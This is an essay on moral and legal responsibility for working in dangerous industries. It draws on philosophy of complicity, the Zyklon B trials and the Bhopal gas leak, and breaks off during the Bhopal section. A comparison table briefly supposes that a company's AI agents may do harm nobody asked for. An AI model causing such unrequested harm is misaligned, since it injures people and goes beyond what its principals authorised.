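# Moral responsibility for taking part in a risky industry, compared with directly causing deaths

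## What separates causing a death from taking part in something that may cause one

Many people work for organisations whose products or plants could kill someone, such as chemical manufacturers, arms makers, laboratories that handle dangerous viruses and, more recently, companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Very few of these workers will ever kill anyone directly, and in some of these industries the feared deaths may never happen. Philosophers and lawyers ask how much responsibility these workers bear for such deaths, and how it compares with that of someone who kills directly.

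In an invented example, Vera wants her neighbour dead and opens the valve of a gas tank, knowing that the gas will drift into his house and kill him. Tom does the accounts for a chemical plant that stores the same gas and might one day leak. Vera is a direct cause, a person whose own act brings about a death with no other person's choice in between. Tom is a participant, a person whose work contributes to a joint activity that causes, or may cause, deaths.

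Almost everyone would judge the two differently, and at least four things could explain why. Tom's bookkeeping could lead to a death only through other people's acts, such as a manager cutting the maintenance budget. Many other people also contribute. It is uncertain whether anyone will die, and nobody at the plant intends a death. Small changes to Vera's story show that each of these can be present without the other three.

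Suppose Vera gives the key of the valve to a man she knows will use it at once to kill the neighbour. The only change is the addition of an intervening agent, a person or system whose own act stands between a contribution and the harm. Or suppose the valve is so stiff that it takes ten people to open it, and Vera is one of ten who all want the neighbour dead. She now acts with others, but nobody's act stands between hers and the death. In a third case, she opens the valve alone, hoping to kill him, on a day when the wind will probably carry the gas out to sea. The only change is that the death is uncertain. In a fourth, she opens the valve alone because the tank would otherwise burst and wreck her workshop. She knows that the neighbour is at home, though she would be glad to hear that he was away. Her act will certainly kill him, but nobody intends his death.

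None of these four versions of Vera seems innocent. So if Tom is innocent, probably no single difference fully explains why. The explanation may be all four differences together, or something that usually accompanies them, such as how little he knew.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Moral responsibility here means answering for what one has done, rather than having a duty, such as a lawyer's responsibility to a client. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes it from causal responsibility. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if she is a salient cause of it. To be morally responsible, she must also have the powers of a responsible agent, which young children lack, and be suitably related to the outcome. In the encyclopedia's example, someone flips a switch and causes an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion,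 but it is doubtful that he is to blame for it. If he could have found out what the switch did and was obliged to, his ignorance would itself be a fault. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance, and it matters a good deal for employees who prefer not to ask about the risks of their work.

Legal responsibility is liability to punishment or damages under the rules of a particular legal system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American courts usually divide causation into two requirements. The dominant standard for the first, "cause in fact", is the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Vera's act meets this test, but Tom's probably does not, since the plant would have found another accountant and still leaked. The second requirement, "proximate cause", is that the connection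 between the act and the outcome is close enough for liability. The law has no precise definition of "close enough", and relies on stock phrases about harm that was remote, unforeseeable or came about in a freakish way.

Another person's later act can break the causal chain at this second stage, but only under narrow conditions. The later person must be a responsible agent who acts voluntarily, without a motive supplied by the first person, and with great culpability, usually with the intent to cause the harm. If the later person is merely careless, the first person remains liable. *Proximate Cause Explained*, a law review essay, describes a New York case, Henningsen v. Markowitz, in which four people's interventions and many months separated a shop owner's wrongdoing from an infant's injury. The court still refused to treat the injury as too remote, because the force he had set in motion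 had not yet "come to rest".

The involvement of other people helps a defendant no more than distance from the harm does. When several people's acts were each necessary for a harm, courts commonly hold each person fully liable. The law is therefore less willing than people ordinarily are to accept either excuse. But it is much more lenient than morality about failing to prevent a harm, for which it usually imposes no liability. A stranger who sees a baby face down in a puddle and walks on may face no liability at all, unless he had a special relationship to the child, had undertaken its care or had put it in danger.

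The but-for test also has a well-known gap when someone else would have caused the same harm. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an assassin, Sassan, who shoots Victor while a second assassin waits, ready to fire if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died anyway. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, uses the case to reject what she calls the difference assumption, that a person can do a harm only if his behaviour settles whether it occurs. Courts agree to the extent that they hold the person whose act actually brought about the harm liable, even with a substitute standing by. More refined tests of causation try to close this gap. For Tom, the case shows only that "the plant would have leaked without me" does not settle the matter by itself.

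Whether an act was wrong is also a separate question from whether the person is to blame. Even if flipping the switch was wrong because of what it did, the man who flipped it may still be blameless. The two judgements can also vary in strength independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports that Warren Quinn compared a police officer who enters a home without permission with a private citizen who does so. The police need less of a reason to make entry permissible, but when they have no good reason, their break-in is at least as bad as the citizen's. Quinn concluded that blame depends far more on motive and expected harm than on how strong a reason it would take to override the right. The same may hold for jobs. Working at a dangerous plant could take rather little justification, but a person who lacks even that could still deserve severe blame.

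### Doing and allowing

According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Woollard's example is a mountain rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third man, Charlie, in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, the other two will die, and it seems permissible to drive on. If instead the boulder blocks the road, and she can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it towards Charlie, pushing it seems forbidden, even though in both cases one man dies and two live.

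The modern debate began with Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot wrote that there is surely something wrong with people who let others starve abroad, but that it would be nonsense to equate this with sending them poisoned food. She argued that the two differ because the duty not to injure people is strict, while the duty to aid them is generally weaker.

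The line between doing and allowing harm has proved hard to draw exactly. In her later work, Foot argued that a person does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to it, or by keeping that sequence going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by removing an obstacle to the sequence or failing to step in. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the doctrine by appeal to rights and drew the line according to whether the person's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or an inaction. Critics complained that he never explained how to tell these apart. On Woollard's view, a person does harm when an unbroken series of "substantial" facts, meaning facts fit to be links in a causal sequence, connects the person's behaviour to something that belongs to the victim. If the behaviour is only a background condition, such as the absence of a barrier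 the person might have provided, the person allows the harm. Removing the victim's own barrier, however, can count as doing harm. Woollard thinks the line matters because people's bodies would not really be their own without protection against both harmful intrusions by others and unlimited demands for help.

Tom doesn't fit neatly into any of these theories. He isn't a bystander, because he works for the plant every day. His accounting work helps keep the plant open, but that is different from keeping a leak going. Many philosophers would group him with people who enable or aid others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a view on which someone who merely helps another agent to kill does not himself cause the death. On this view, a man may drive terrorists to the place where they will shoot a policeman if his family will otherwise die, but he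 may not shoot the policeman himself for the same reason.

That concedes less to participants than it first appears to, because the driver can weigh his family's lives against the policeman's, whereas Tom has only a salary to weigh. Foot also thought people could not escape the duty not to injure by delegating. In her view, rescuing five people from torture would not justify torturing one person or getting someone else to do it. This can be consistent with the concession, since getting someone to kill may well be worse than helping someone already set on killing. Complicity is responsibility for someone else's wrong, acquired by contributing to it, and theories of complicity examine what assistance amounts to.

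### Intending and foreseeing

The doctrine of double effect holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm intentionally. A person intends a result if she aims at it, as an end or as a means, and merely foresees it if she expects it without aiming at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard example of a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's will, and a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target and expects the same number of civilian deaths nearby. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the terror bombing and may permit the tactical bombing.

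The doctrine of double effect permits harm as a side effect only if the good at stake is large enough to offset it, and plausible versions also require the agent to keep the harm as small as possible. People remain responsible for the side effects of what they do, as Foot showed with merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous and unemployed gravediggers who passed on the same oil to drum up trade. The gravediggers needed people to die, while the merchants could say that death was no part of their plan. She counted both as murderers and added that earning a living cannot justify killing innocent people, whether or not the deaths are intended. The same reasoning counts against anyone who knows that his firm's product will kill and pleads that he only wants the wages.

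Foot came to think that intention explains rather little about when it is wrong to cause a death. She imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. Making the gas seems wrong, even though nobody wants the sixth patient to die and his death would help no one. The duty not to injure explains this judgment, but the doctrine of double effect does not easily do so.

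Others doubt the distinction on more general grounds. In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon says he finds it intuitively appealing but knows of no satisfying theory of why it should matter morally whether a result is intended or only foreseen. It is also hard to say when a harm is so closely tied to the chosen means that it must count as intended too. Quinn's companion article of 1989, on double effect, offers one answer to both worries. He argues that the forbidden choices are worse because they presume that the victim is available for one's purposes. Tom's plant endangers the people who live beside it, but they do not serve its purposes. Tom also does not know that any of them will die, whereas Foot's merchants do know that their choice will kill.

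### The consequentialist's objection, and moral constraints

Consequentialists judge acts by the states of affairs they bring about, and deny that either distinction matters in itself. The neighbour dies whether Vera gasses him gladly, gasses him with regret or watches him choke. James Rachels used two cases to argue against the distinction between doing and allowing. In the first, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In the second, Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels argued that if Jones is no better than Smith, then killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

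Critics have attacked both the pair and the inference drawn from it. Scott Hill points out that Jones could choose between killing and letting die, whereas Smith could not. A third man who finds the boy drowning and kills him anyway seems worse than either. Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, replies that a factor may matter in some settings and make no difference in others. Quinn's separation of blame from justification seems more useful here. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so the pair shows at most that they are equally to blame. It doesn't show how much good it would take to justify each kind of act, which is the doctrine's concern.

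Consequentialists can still treat Vera as worse than Tom, because people who aim at a death make it more likely. Foot noted that the driver of a runaway tram who steers towards one workman to spare five will not go after him if he escapes, while a judge who needs an innocent man's death to calm a mob must find another way to kill him if the hanging fails. Killing is also usually easier to avoid than letting die, which Jonathan Bennett thought really explained the common view. But these are differences of degree, and they can sometimes favour the opposite judgement. A small chance of a great many deaths might count for more than one certain death, depending on which theory of risk is right.

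Their opponents, deontologists, believe in moral constraints, which are rules against certain kinds of act that hold even when breaking them would have better results. People on AI safety forums call such a rule a "deontological bar". In the usual example, a constraint against killing forbids a surgeon from killing one healthy person for his organs, even to save five dying patients. According to Rawling's *Deontology*, a consequentialist may have to kill an innocent person if that is the only way to stop other people from committing more such killings, while a deontologist may refuse. Some constraints are absolute, but McNaughton and Rawling (2011) explain in *Deontological ethics* that others may be broken if that is the only way to avoid catastrophe.

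Whether Tom has broken the absolute constraint depends on which acts it covers. He has not broken it if it forbids only intending deaths, or if it forbids killing and helping or risking does not count as killing. His work may still be wrong, depending on what good the plant does, how likely a leak is, what he knew and what he could have changed. A constraint that also covered helping or risking would apply to him, but it would need a limit to avoid forbidding ordinary driving and most of industry.

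The table applies the four differences to eight groups of participants, as things stood before any death. The suppliers of poison gas are closest to Vera, and the support staff of a frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI systems) are closest to Tom.

| Participants | Another agent's act in between | Many contributors | Deaths uncertain | Nobody aims at deaths |
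|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of Zyklon B, the pesticide that the SS used to gas prisoners | Yes | Yes | No, for a supplier who knew of this use | No: the SS did |
| Staff of the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where gas leaked in 1984 | Yes, for most staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the outset | No: the bomb was a weapon |
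| Researchers who make viruses more dangerous in order to study them | Sometimes: an accident in one's own hands needs nobody else | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone releases a virus on purpose |
| Staff of a company whose chatbot may play a part in a user's death | Yes: the system's replies and the user's own act | Yes | Yes | Not always: the user may |
| Staff of a company whose AI agents may do harm that nobody asked for | Yes: the system's | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as people are concerned |
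| Researchers who make a frontier AI company's systems more capable | Yes, in most scenarios | Yes | Yes: they may never happen | Yes, barring deliberate misuse |
| Accountants, recruiters and other support staff at the same company | Yes, usually several | Yes | Yes: they may never happen | Yes, barring deliberate misuse |

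## The suppliers of Zyklon B: helping others to kill, knowingly

The suppliers of Zyklon B most resemble Vera because their customer, the SS, which ran the Nazi concentration camps, was already committing mass murder with the gas, so further deaths were certain. The uncertain points were how much each supplier knew and what part he had played in the sales. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, who owned the pesticide firm Tesch & Stabenow, his deputy Karl Weinbacher, and the firm's senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to hang and acquitted Drosihn.

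### The trial in Hamburg

According to *The Zyklon B Case*, the official law report on the trial, Tesch & Stabenow supplied gas and equipment for disinfecting buildings, including army barracks and concentration camps. It also sent out technicians and taught soldiers and SS men to use the gas. Zyklon B was almost entirely prussic acid, and was used in wartime mainly to kill lice. Tesch & Stabenow was the exclusive agent for it east of the river Elbe, but another company made the gas and sent it straight to the customers, so the firm could supply Auschwitz without handling any of it.

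The three men were charged with supplying gas for exterminating Allied prisoners, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used". The judge advocate, a lawyer who advised the court, told its members that they had to be sure of three facts: that Zyklon B had killed Allied nationals, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. Most of the argument was about knowledge, because the gas had a legitimate use in the same camps. Tesch's counsel also argued that even a seller who knew something of the killing would commit no war crime by supplying a material with ordinary uses.

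The most damaging evidence came from Tesch's former employees. Emil Sehm, a bookkeeper, said that in the autumn of 1942 he had found a travel report in the files describing a meeting between Tesch and army leaders. The leaders had told Tesch that burying the growing number of Jews being shot was becoming unhygienic, and had proposed killing Jews with prussic acid instead. According to Sehm, Tesch recommended releasing the gas in a closed space, as was done to kill vermin, and promised to train the SS. Sehm wrote a note about the report and burned it the next day on a friend's advice. Anna Uenzelmann, a stenographer, testified that Tesch had told her about the gassings in about June 1942 and had seemed as shocked as she was. Erna Biagini, who ran the registry, remembered only a report that the gas could be used on human beings.

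These accounts are hard to reconcile. According to Sehm, Tesch helped to devise the method, but Uenzelmann described him as horrified to learn of it. Tesch denied everything, and his counsel asked why someone so careful would leave a state secret where any of his staff could read it. But Sehm and Uenzelmann agreed that Tesch knew by 1942, the one point that the charge required. The prosecutor said that deliveries to Auschwitz kept growing after that, reaching nearly two tons a month in early 1944.

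Nobody gave direct evidence of this kind against Weinbacher, and the prosecution relied on his position. Tesch travelled for as many as 200 days a year, and in his absence Weinbacher ran the firm with full authority and had access to its books and travel reports. His counsel replied that killing people took far less gas than killing insects, so the extra demand would not have been noticeable. The judge advocate asked whether a man paid partly by commission would have kept watching the figures for one of the firm's less profitable activities. The court inferred from how the firm worked that Weinbacher knew, and convicted him, which seems a weak basis for a death sentence.

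Drosihn was a zoologist who checked delousing chambers and spent about half the year travelling. He had visited three camps, though not Auschwitz, and claimed to have told Tesch that he had seen things in those camps that were contrary to human dignity. He denied knowing about the gassings. The judge advocate told the court that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the transfer of gas to Auschwitz, knowing how it was used could not make him guilty. The law report records the verdicts without the court's reasons, so the court may have acquitted him because he lacked influence, because the prosecution had not proved that he knew, or both.

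"Influence" here more plausibly means control over the help than the power to stop the crime. Courts convict a lookout of helping with a robbery even though he usually could not have stopped it. Tesch and Weinbacher decided whether to accept the SS's orders, while Drosihn had no say in them. The same condition would explain why some people who said they had known were never tried. Weinbacher's counsel complained that he was only an employee, like Sehm and Biagini, and that nobody was taking action against them. But Sehm, a bookkeeper like Tom, had no control over the help despite his knowledge, whereas the court decided that Weinbacher, who did have control, also knew.

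After the verdict, Tesch's counsel pleaded that the SS had put enormous pressure on his client and would have found other means without him. This is close to the replaceability argument that comes up with the Manhattan Project. Weinbacher's counsel said that refusing would have put his client in the hands of the Gestapo, and that Weinbacher, as an employee, might have thought Tesch was responsible for how the gas was used. Both men were executed despite these pleas.

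### The directors of IG Farben

In 1947 and 1948, American judges at Nuremberg tried directors of the chemical company IG Farben, which owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch, the distributor of Zyklon B. Three of the defendants, Mann, Hoerlein and Wurster, sat on Degesch's supervisory board. In United States Military Tribunal VI's *Decision and Judgment of the Tribunal, Statement by Judge Hebert, and Sentences* (1948), the judges accepted that Degesch had supplied the SS with large quantities of the gas and that the SS had used it for mass extermination. But they acquitted all three men on the Zyklon B charge because they found no proof that the men had "any persuasive influence" on how Degesch was run or "any significant knowledge" of what the SS did with the gas.

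The board rarely met, and the reports it received were not very informative. Gerhard Peters, who ran Degesch, did know about the extermination programme. He testified that in the summer of 1943 a man named Gerstein had sworn him to secrecy on pain of death and then told him about it. Peters said that he kept the secret and that none of the defendants knew.

The judges also refused to infer knowledge from the size of the deliveries alone, because crowded, unsanitary camps would need a lot of insecticide in any case. BASF's *Chemical Warfare Agents and Zyklon B* adds that sales did not rise significantly after the mass killings at Auschwitz began. BASF has an interest in the matter, as one of the firms that formed IG Farben, but its statement fits what Weinbacher's counsel said about quantities.

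Knowledge and influence mattered in both trials, but the courts seem to have required different degrees of proof. The Nuremberg judges applied the rule that when credible evidence reasonably supports both a guilty and an innocent conclusion, judges must accept the innocent one. Weinbacher might well have been acquitted under that rule. Still, he had run a small firm for much of each year, whereas the directors had attended occasional meetings of a company that someone else managed.

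The acquitted directors might still have been morally to blame for not knowing. But if Peters was the only person at Degesch who knew, and he feared for his life, asking more questions at a board meeting might have achieved nothing. Weinbacher had less of an excuse, because even if he never read the travel report that Sehm described, it was in his own office.

### Why a helper answers for someone else's killing

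The law can hold people like Tesch liable, although the rule about intervening agents seems at first to give him a defence because the SS men killed voluntarily and on purpose. The prosecutor called the accused "accessories before the fact", meaning people who help with a crime before it happens.

Sanford Kadish, a criminal law scholar at Berkeley, explained in an influential 1985 article why the law needs this category. Capps treats Kadish's explanation as the conventional one and says it rests on the doctrine of intervening causes. Because the killer chooses freely, the law does not treat the helper as a cause of the death. Instead, it holds the helper liable for the killer's crime because he assisted it. The helper's liability therefore derives from the killer's. If the SS had used Tesch's gas only on lice, Tesch would not have been liable for murder.

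The Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner thought that this gave free choice too large a role. Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that someone who pays a hitman to kill an enemy plainly causes the death. The hitman could change his mind, but the wind could also change after someone throws a ball, and we still think that throwing has effects. A defender of Kadish can give up the claim about free will and keep the rest. Kutz (2007) suggests in *Causeless complicity* that it is enough if the influences on a decision do not fully determine it, since we then cannot say that the crime depended on the help.

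On Gardner's own view, killers and helpers both contribute causally to a death, but a killer does so other than by contributing to someone else's killing. A father who leaves his small child locked in the house without food for a month kills her. If he instead fails to stop another person from poisoning her, he may be complicit in her death, but the poisoner killed her. Tesch likewise contributed to the deaths through the SS. Each person is responsible for his own acts, and Tesch's included helping the SS to kill.

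*Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action* helps to explain why the SS men's guilt does not reduce Tesch's. It compares a man who brings about a killing through another free agent with one who fires the gun himself. It concludes that the other agent's presence does not in itself make the first man less responsible, though there is now a second person to blame. If that is right, Tesch would need some ground other than the SS men's role, such as ignorance or coercion, to claim that he was less responsible.

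Gardner also thinks that failing to prevent a wrong can sometimes make a person an accomplice, though he accepts that people should usually attend to their own conduct first, because they have more control over it. The judge advocate's remark about Drosihn is therefore relevant here too, since a technician who could not have prevented the deliveries would not be an accomplice through failing to prevent them. If he also played no part in them, there is little to blame him for.

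### Help that makes no difference

A causal theory has trouble with help that turns out to be unnecessary. In a 1987 New Zealand case, a man named Larkin overheard people at a party planning to rob a liquor store. He said he decided to keep watch outside without telling them. He came too late to help with the burglary, and the appeal court convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. Kutz imagines that Larkin had arrived in time, but that one of the burglars' friends had shouted a warning a moment before he could. Larkin's presence would have changed nothing about the burglary, but Kutz thinks he would still be an accomplice.

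For Kutz, complicity depends mainly on the helper's state of mind, which must be directed both at his own act and at the other person's. The act need only be of a kind that could have helped. The law forbids such acts in general because they tend to make crimes more likely, but a prosecutor need not prove causation in every case. His main example is the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending abusive interrogations after 2001. Many of the abuses would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused, and Kutz wants to explain how the lawyers could still be complicit.

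Gardner replies that help which has no effect is only attempted help. It may be wrong, but it is not complicity, just as attempted murder is not murder. On his view, unneeded help can still have an effect, as when a burglar uses a friend's tools but could have broken in without them. Kutz accepts that a crime with the help differs from one without it, but says that not every difference counts. If someone hands a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one, the murder also differs, but the shirt has nothing to do with the death.

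This dispute makes no difference to Tesch's responsibility for the gas that the SS used to kill people. It would matter for a consignment that the SS ordered as a reserve for the gas chambers and never opened. Gardner would presumably call supplying it a failed attempt to help, while Kutz could count the supplier as an accomplice to the killings. Kutz's answer seems closer to how most people would judge a man who knowingly supplied that reserve. But Gardner can condemn the man just as severely for what he tried to do, so they may disagree more about what to call the wrong than about how serious it is.

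Kutz's view faces a different difficulty with suppliers who do not care about the deaths. As far as anyone can tell, Tesch's aim was to sell gas. Like Foot's merchants, who sold poisonous oil, he could say that the deaths were no part of his plan. Courts differ on whether this matters. Kutz reports that in Britain and the Commonwealth a helper need only know that his act will tend to assist a crime, whereas the dominant American rule requires him to have the purpose of assisting it. Under the American rule, a prosecutor in Hamburg would have had to prove that Tesch had that purpose.

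One could reply that a man who knowingly fills an order for gas to kill prisoners does intend to assist, whatever he wants the money for. This is convincing if Sehm was right that Tesch advised on the method and offered to train the killers. It is less convincing if Tesch merely kept shipping his usual product after learning how the customer was using it. In that case, a theory that requires only knowledge gives the more believable verdict.

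### Degrees of blame

Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that someone who knowingly contributes to a wrong is complicit even if he doesn't join in or share the wrongdoer's purpose, and even if his contribution is only potential. They then ask how much he is to blame. The law is often crude about this. An English statute of 1861, for example, lets courts punish anyone who aids a serious crime as though he had committed it himself.

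Their formula has four factors, which a summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes out as follows:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is how blameworthy the act of complicity is, before considering anything in its favour. BF, the badness factor, is how bad the main wrong is. RF, the responsibility factor, depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew he was contributing and knew that what he contributed to was wrong. CF, the contribution factor, covers how essential his help was, how close it was to the harm, whether it could be reversed and whether he helped plan the wrong. SP is how far he shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

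Under this account, culpable ignorance does not excuse a helper. If he had no means of knowing, his responsibility factor is zero, and so is his blame, because the factor appears in both halves of the formula. Both are also zero if coercion made his act involuntary.

The badness factor measures the wrong itself, not the wrongdoer's guilt. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim does. Jim has done the worse thing, but he acted under duress, so Sam is more to blame. Lepora and Goodin think the law goes wrong when it ties the helper's guilt to the killer's. They disagree here with Kadish's account, or at least with any version of it in which a killer's excuse would also reduce the helper's guilt.

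The table applies the formula to the three men in Hamburg, using invented numbers. Badness is 10 throughout, responsibility and contribution run from 0 to 1, and shared purpose runs from 0 to 10.

| Person and assumption | RF | BF | CF | SP | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesch, if he knew and advised the SS | 1 | 10 | 0.6 | 1 | 7 |
| Weinbacher, if he knew | 1 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
| Weinbacher, if he did not know but should have | 0.5 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
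| Drosihn, if he knew but had no part in the sales | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two rows for Weinbacher show how law and morality can differ. Under the charge as the prosecution had framed it, he was innocent if he should have known but did not, though under the formula he still bears some blame. Our uncertainty about whether he knew is a reason to hesitate between the two rows, but it would be a mistake to average them, because he either knew or did not.

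Drosihn scores zero only if his technical work is treated as separate from the sales. If his skill helped the firm to keep the SS as a customer, and he knew what the gas was for, his contribution might be 0.02 and his blame 0.2. The judge advocate's test would acquit him in either case. If he contributed nothing but approved of the killing, the second half of the formula would still give him a positive score, which is odd. Lepora and Goodin avoid this by saying that someone whose acts could make no causal contribution isn't complicit at all, although he may be blameworthy for something else. The formula therefore applies only to people whose acts could have made a causal contribution.

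Tesch may have done more than contribute to the killing. Lepora and Goodin treat people whose acts are part of the wrong itself as "co-principals", who do something worse than contribute. The summary's example is a team of consultants who customise and install a database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. If Tesch proposed the method and undertook to train the men who would use it, he was more like those consultants than like a shopkeeper. If Uenzelmann's account is the whole truth, Tesch was a contributor who learned what his customer was doing and kept selling.

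A serious objection to the formula is that it seems to exaggerate small contributions to very large crimes. If badness rises in proportion to the number of victims, a typist who knowingly made one ten-thousandth of the contribution to a million murders would score as high as someone fully responsible for a hundred, which few people would accept. Lepora and Goodin could answer that the typist's help was not essential in any realistic version of events, so her contribution was far smaller than one ten-thousandth. They could also say that the formula is only for comparing people who took part in the same wrong, where the badness cancels out. The second answer seems safer, but it would mean the formula can't be used to compare Tom with Vera, whose cases involve different harms.

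### When no one means to kill

In the Hamburg case, the deaths were certain and the buyer intended them. Neither is true of most dangerous industries. All four accounts of complicity require a main wrongdoer whom the helper assists, but if a valve fails at Tom's plant, there may be no murderer from whom his liability could derive and no killing for him to contribute to. A manager might have been careless, and Tom might be complicit in that, but carelessness is a lesser wrong than murder even when the result is the same. People who compare the staff of AI companies to camp guards overlook this difference.

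Knowledge also means something different in such industries, where people like Tom know only of a risk. In a later paper, Kadish asked whether reckless help, given by someone who is aware of a risk but doesn't know that a crime will follow, could ever justify criminal liability. Kutz explains that lawyers are wary of saying yes because almost any act can assist somebody's crime, and the requirement about the helper's state of mind is one of the main limits on the law of complicity.

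Drosihn's ordinary duties included fumigating ships in the Hamburg docks. If a tin had leaked there and killed a docker, the 1946 verdicts would help very little in deciding what he, Tesch or the bookkeeper was responsible for.

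## Bhopal: many contributors to one industrial accident

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Hardly anyone thinks the deaths were intended. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India, whose majority owner was the American company Union Carbide. Executives, engineers, maintenance workers and government officials had all done something that helped cause the leak or made it deadlier, but none of them was helping a murderer, as Tesch was.

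### The night of 2–3 December 1984

The plant made its pesticide from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a very toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. By 1984 the plant was losing money and its owners wanted to sell it. Peterson (2008), in *Bhopal Plant Disaster*, reports that it was running at about a fifth of capacity, and that managers had cut each shift in the MIC unit from three supervisors and twelve workers to one supervisor and six workers. In October the staff turned their remaining raw materials into about 62 tons of MIC and put about 40 tons of it into a single tank, number 610. According to Macleod (2014), in *Impressions of Bhopal*, this filled the tank to more than 80 per cent, although it was designed to be no more than 50 per cent full.

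At about 9:30 on the evening of 2 December, workers began washing out pipes near the tanks. On the generally accepted account, nobody had inserted a slip blind, a plate that stops water from running back towards the tanks, and one or two of the drain valves were blocked. The man washing the pipes noticed the blockage, stopped and reported it, but his superior told him to carry on. The water backed up and entered tank 610 through two valves, one of which should have been closed.

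By 11 pm the pressure in the tank had risen from 2 to 25 pounds per square inch. Nobody was alarmed, because readings often varied that much. Workers smelled gas at about 11:30, found a small leak and discussed it over tea. At 12:30 the gauge read 55. The control room operator went out to the tank, heard it rumbling and felt the heat through the concrete above it.

The plant had several devices for such an emergency. A refrigeration system should have kept the MIC cool, but managers had switched it off months earlier and used the coolant elsewhere. A scrubber should have neutralised escaping gas with caustic soda, but when the operator tried to start it, the soda did not flow. A flare tower should have burned the gas, but a corroded pipe had put it out of action. Water sprays worked but could not reach the top of the stack, where the gas was pouring out. The staff sounded a siren for the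 town and turned it off after a few minutes. The gas escaped for about two hours, and many of the people who ran from it ran downwind. Macleod thinks that many of them might have been saved if they had known to hold a wet cloth over the mouth and nose and to stay indoors or flee across the wind.

Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of more than ten. The Indian government first estimated about 2,000 immediate deaths. Official records now give 5,295 total deaths, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*. Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, gives 3,800 immediate deaths, reports estimates of up to 10,000 for the first few days, and adds 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. A medical study, *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure*, puts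 the total at up to 30,000. The figures differ partly because they cover different periods. It is also hard to prove what killed someone years after the leak, and many survivors left the city before researchers could follow them.

### Two accounts of the cause

In March 1985 Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said that the company had not used the word "sabotage", but that the water might have been let in deliberately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. The company later became more definite. The fullest version of the claim is in Kalelkar (1988), *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, a conference paper by a consultant at the engineering firm Arthur D. Little. CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power* summarises the paper's claim that a disgruntled off-duty employee removed a pressure gauge from the tank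 and attached a water hose, hoping to spoil a batch of chemicals. CrimeTalk also points out that Kalelkar, presented as independent, had belonged to the team that Union Carbide set up to investigate the leak.

Macleod, a chemical engineer, calls the evidence for sabotage circumstantial. It includes a missing gauge, a hose left running and altered log sheets, and everyone who was on shift disputes it. But the account that water entered while pipes were being washed, which an official Indian investigation accepted, also has gaps. The water would have had to climb seven metres and travel about 150 metres along a pipe, through valves that were supposedly closed. When investigators drilled into that pipe two months later, they found no water. Macleod concludes that it is now too late to be sure how the water got in. Both sides also had reasons to prefer their own version. The workers on shift,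 for example, would have been the obvious suspects in a case of sabotage.

The other account blames design, cost cuts and neglected warnings. A savings programme in 1983 made deep cuts to staffing, maintenance and training. Union Carbide had audited the plant's safety in 1982 but did not follow up the recommendations, and union leaders who raised safety concerns lost their jobs. A local journalist, Raj Keswani, wrote repeatedly about the danger without effect. In September 1984 Union Carbide's management received a safety survey of the sister plant in West Virginia. A campaign group reports in Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal* that the survey described how leaking water could start a runaway reaction in an MIC tank.

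Governments contributed too. According to Peterson, the central government refused to let the company import MIC, so it had to make the chemical in Bhopal. In 1975 the state government set aside a district for hazardous plants about 15 miles from the city centre, but the state's planning board classed the plant as "general industry" the next year. The Los Angeles Times article *Carbide’s Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* reported that the state's lawyers later blamed Union Carbide for the entire disaster.

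The two accounts mostly explain different things, although people often treat them as rivals. Sabotage would explain how water entered the tank, but not why the tank held 40 tons, why the scrubber failed or why so many people lived beside the plant without knowing what to do in a leak.

### If one worker did it

According to Macleod, Union Carbide argued in 1985 that no safety system can guard against deliberate malice. If that is right and there was a saboteur, the company's managers could say that the disaster was his doing. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic analysis of such defences in *Causation in the Law* (1959).

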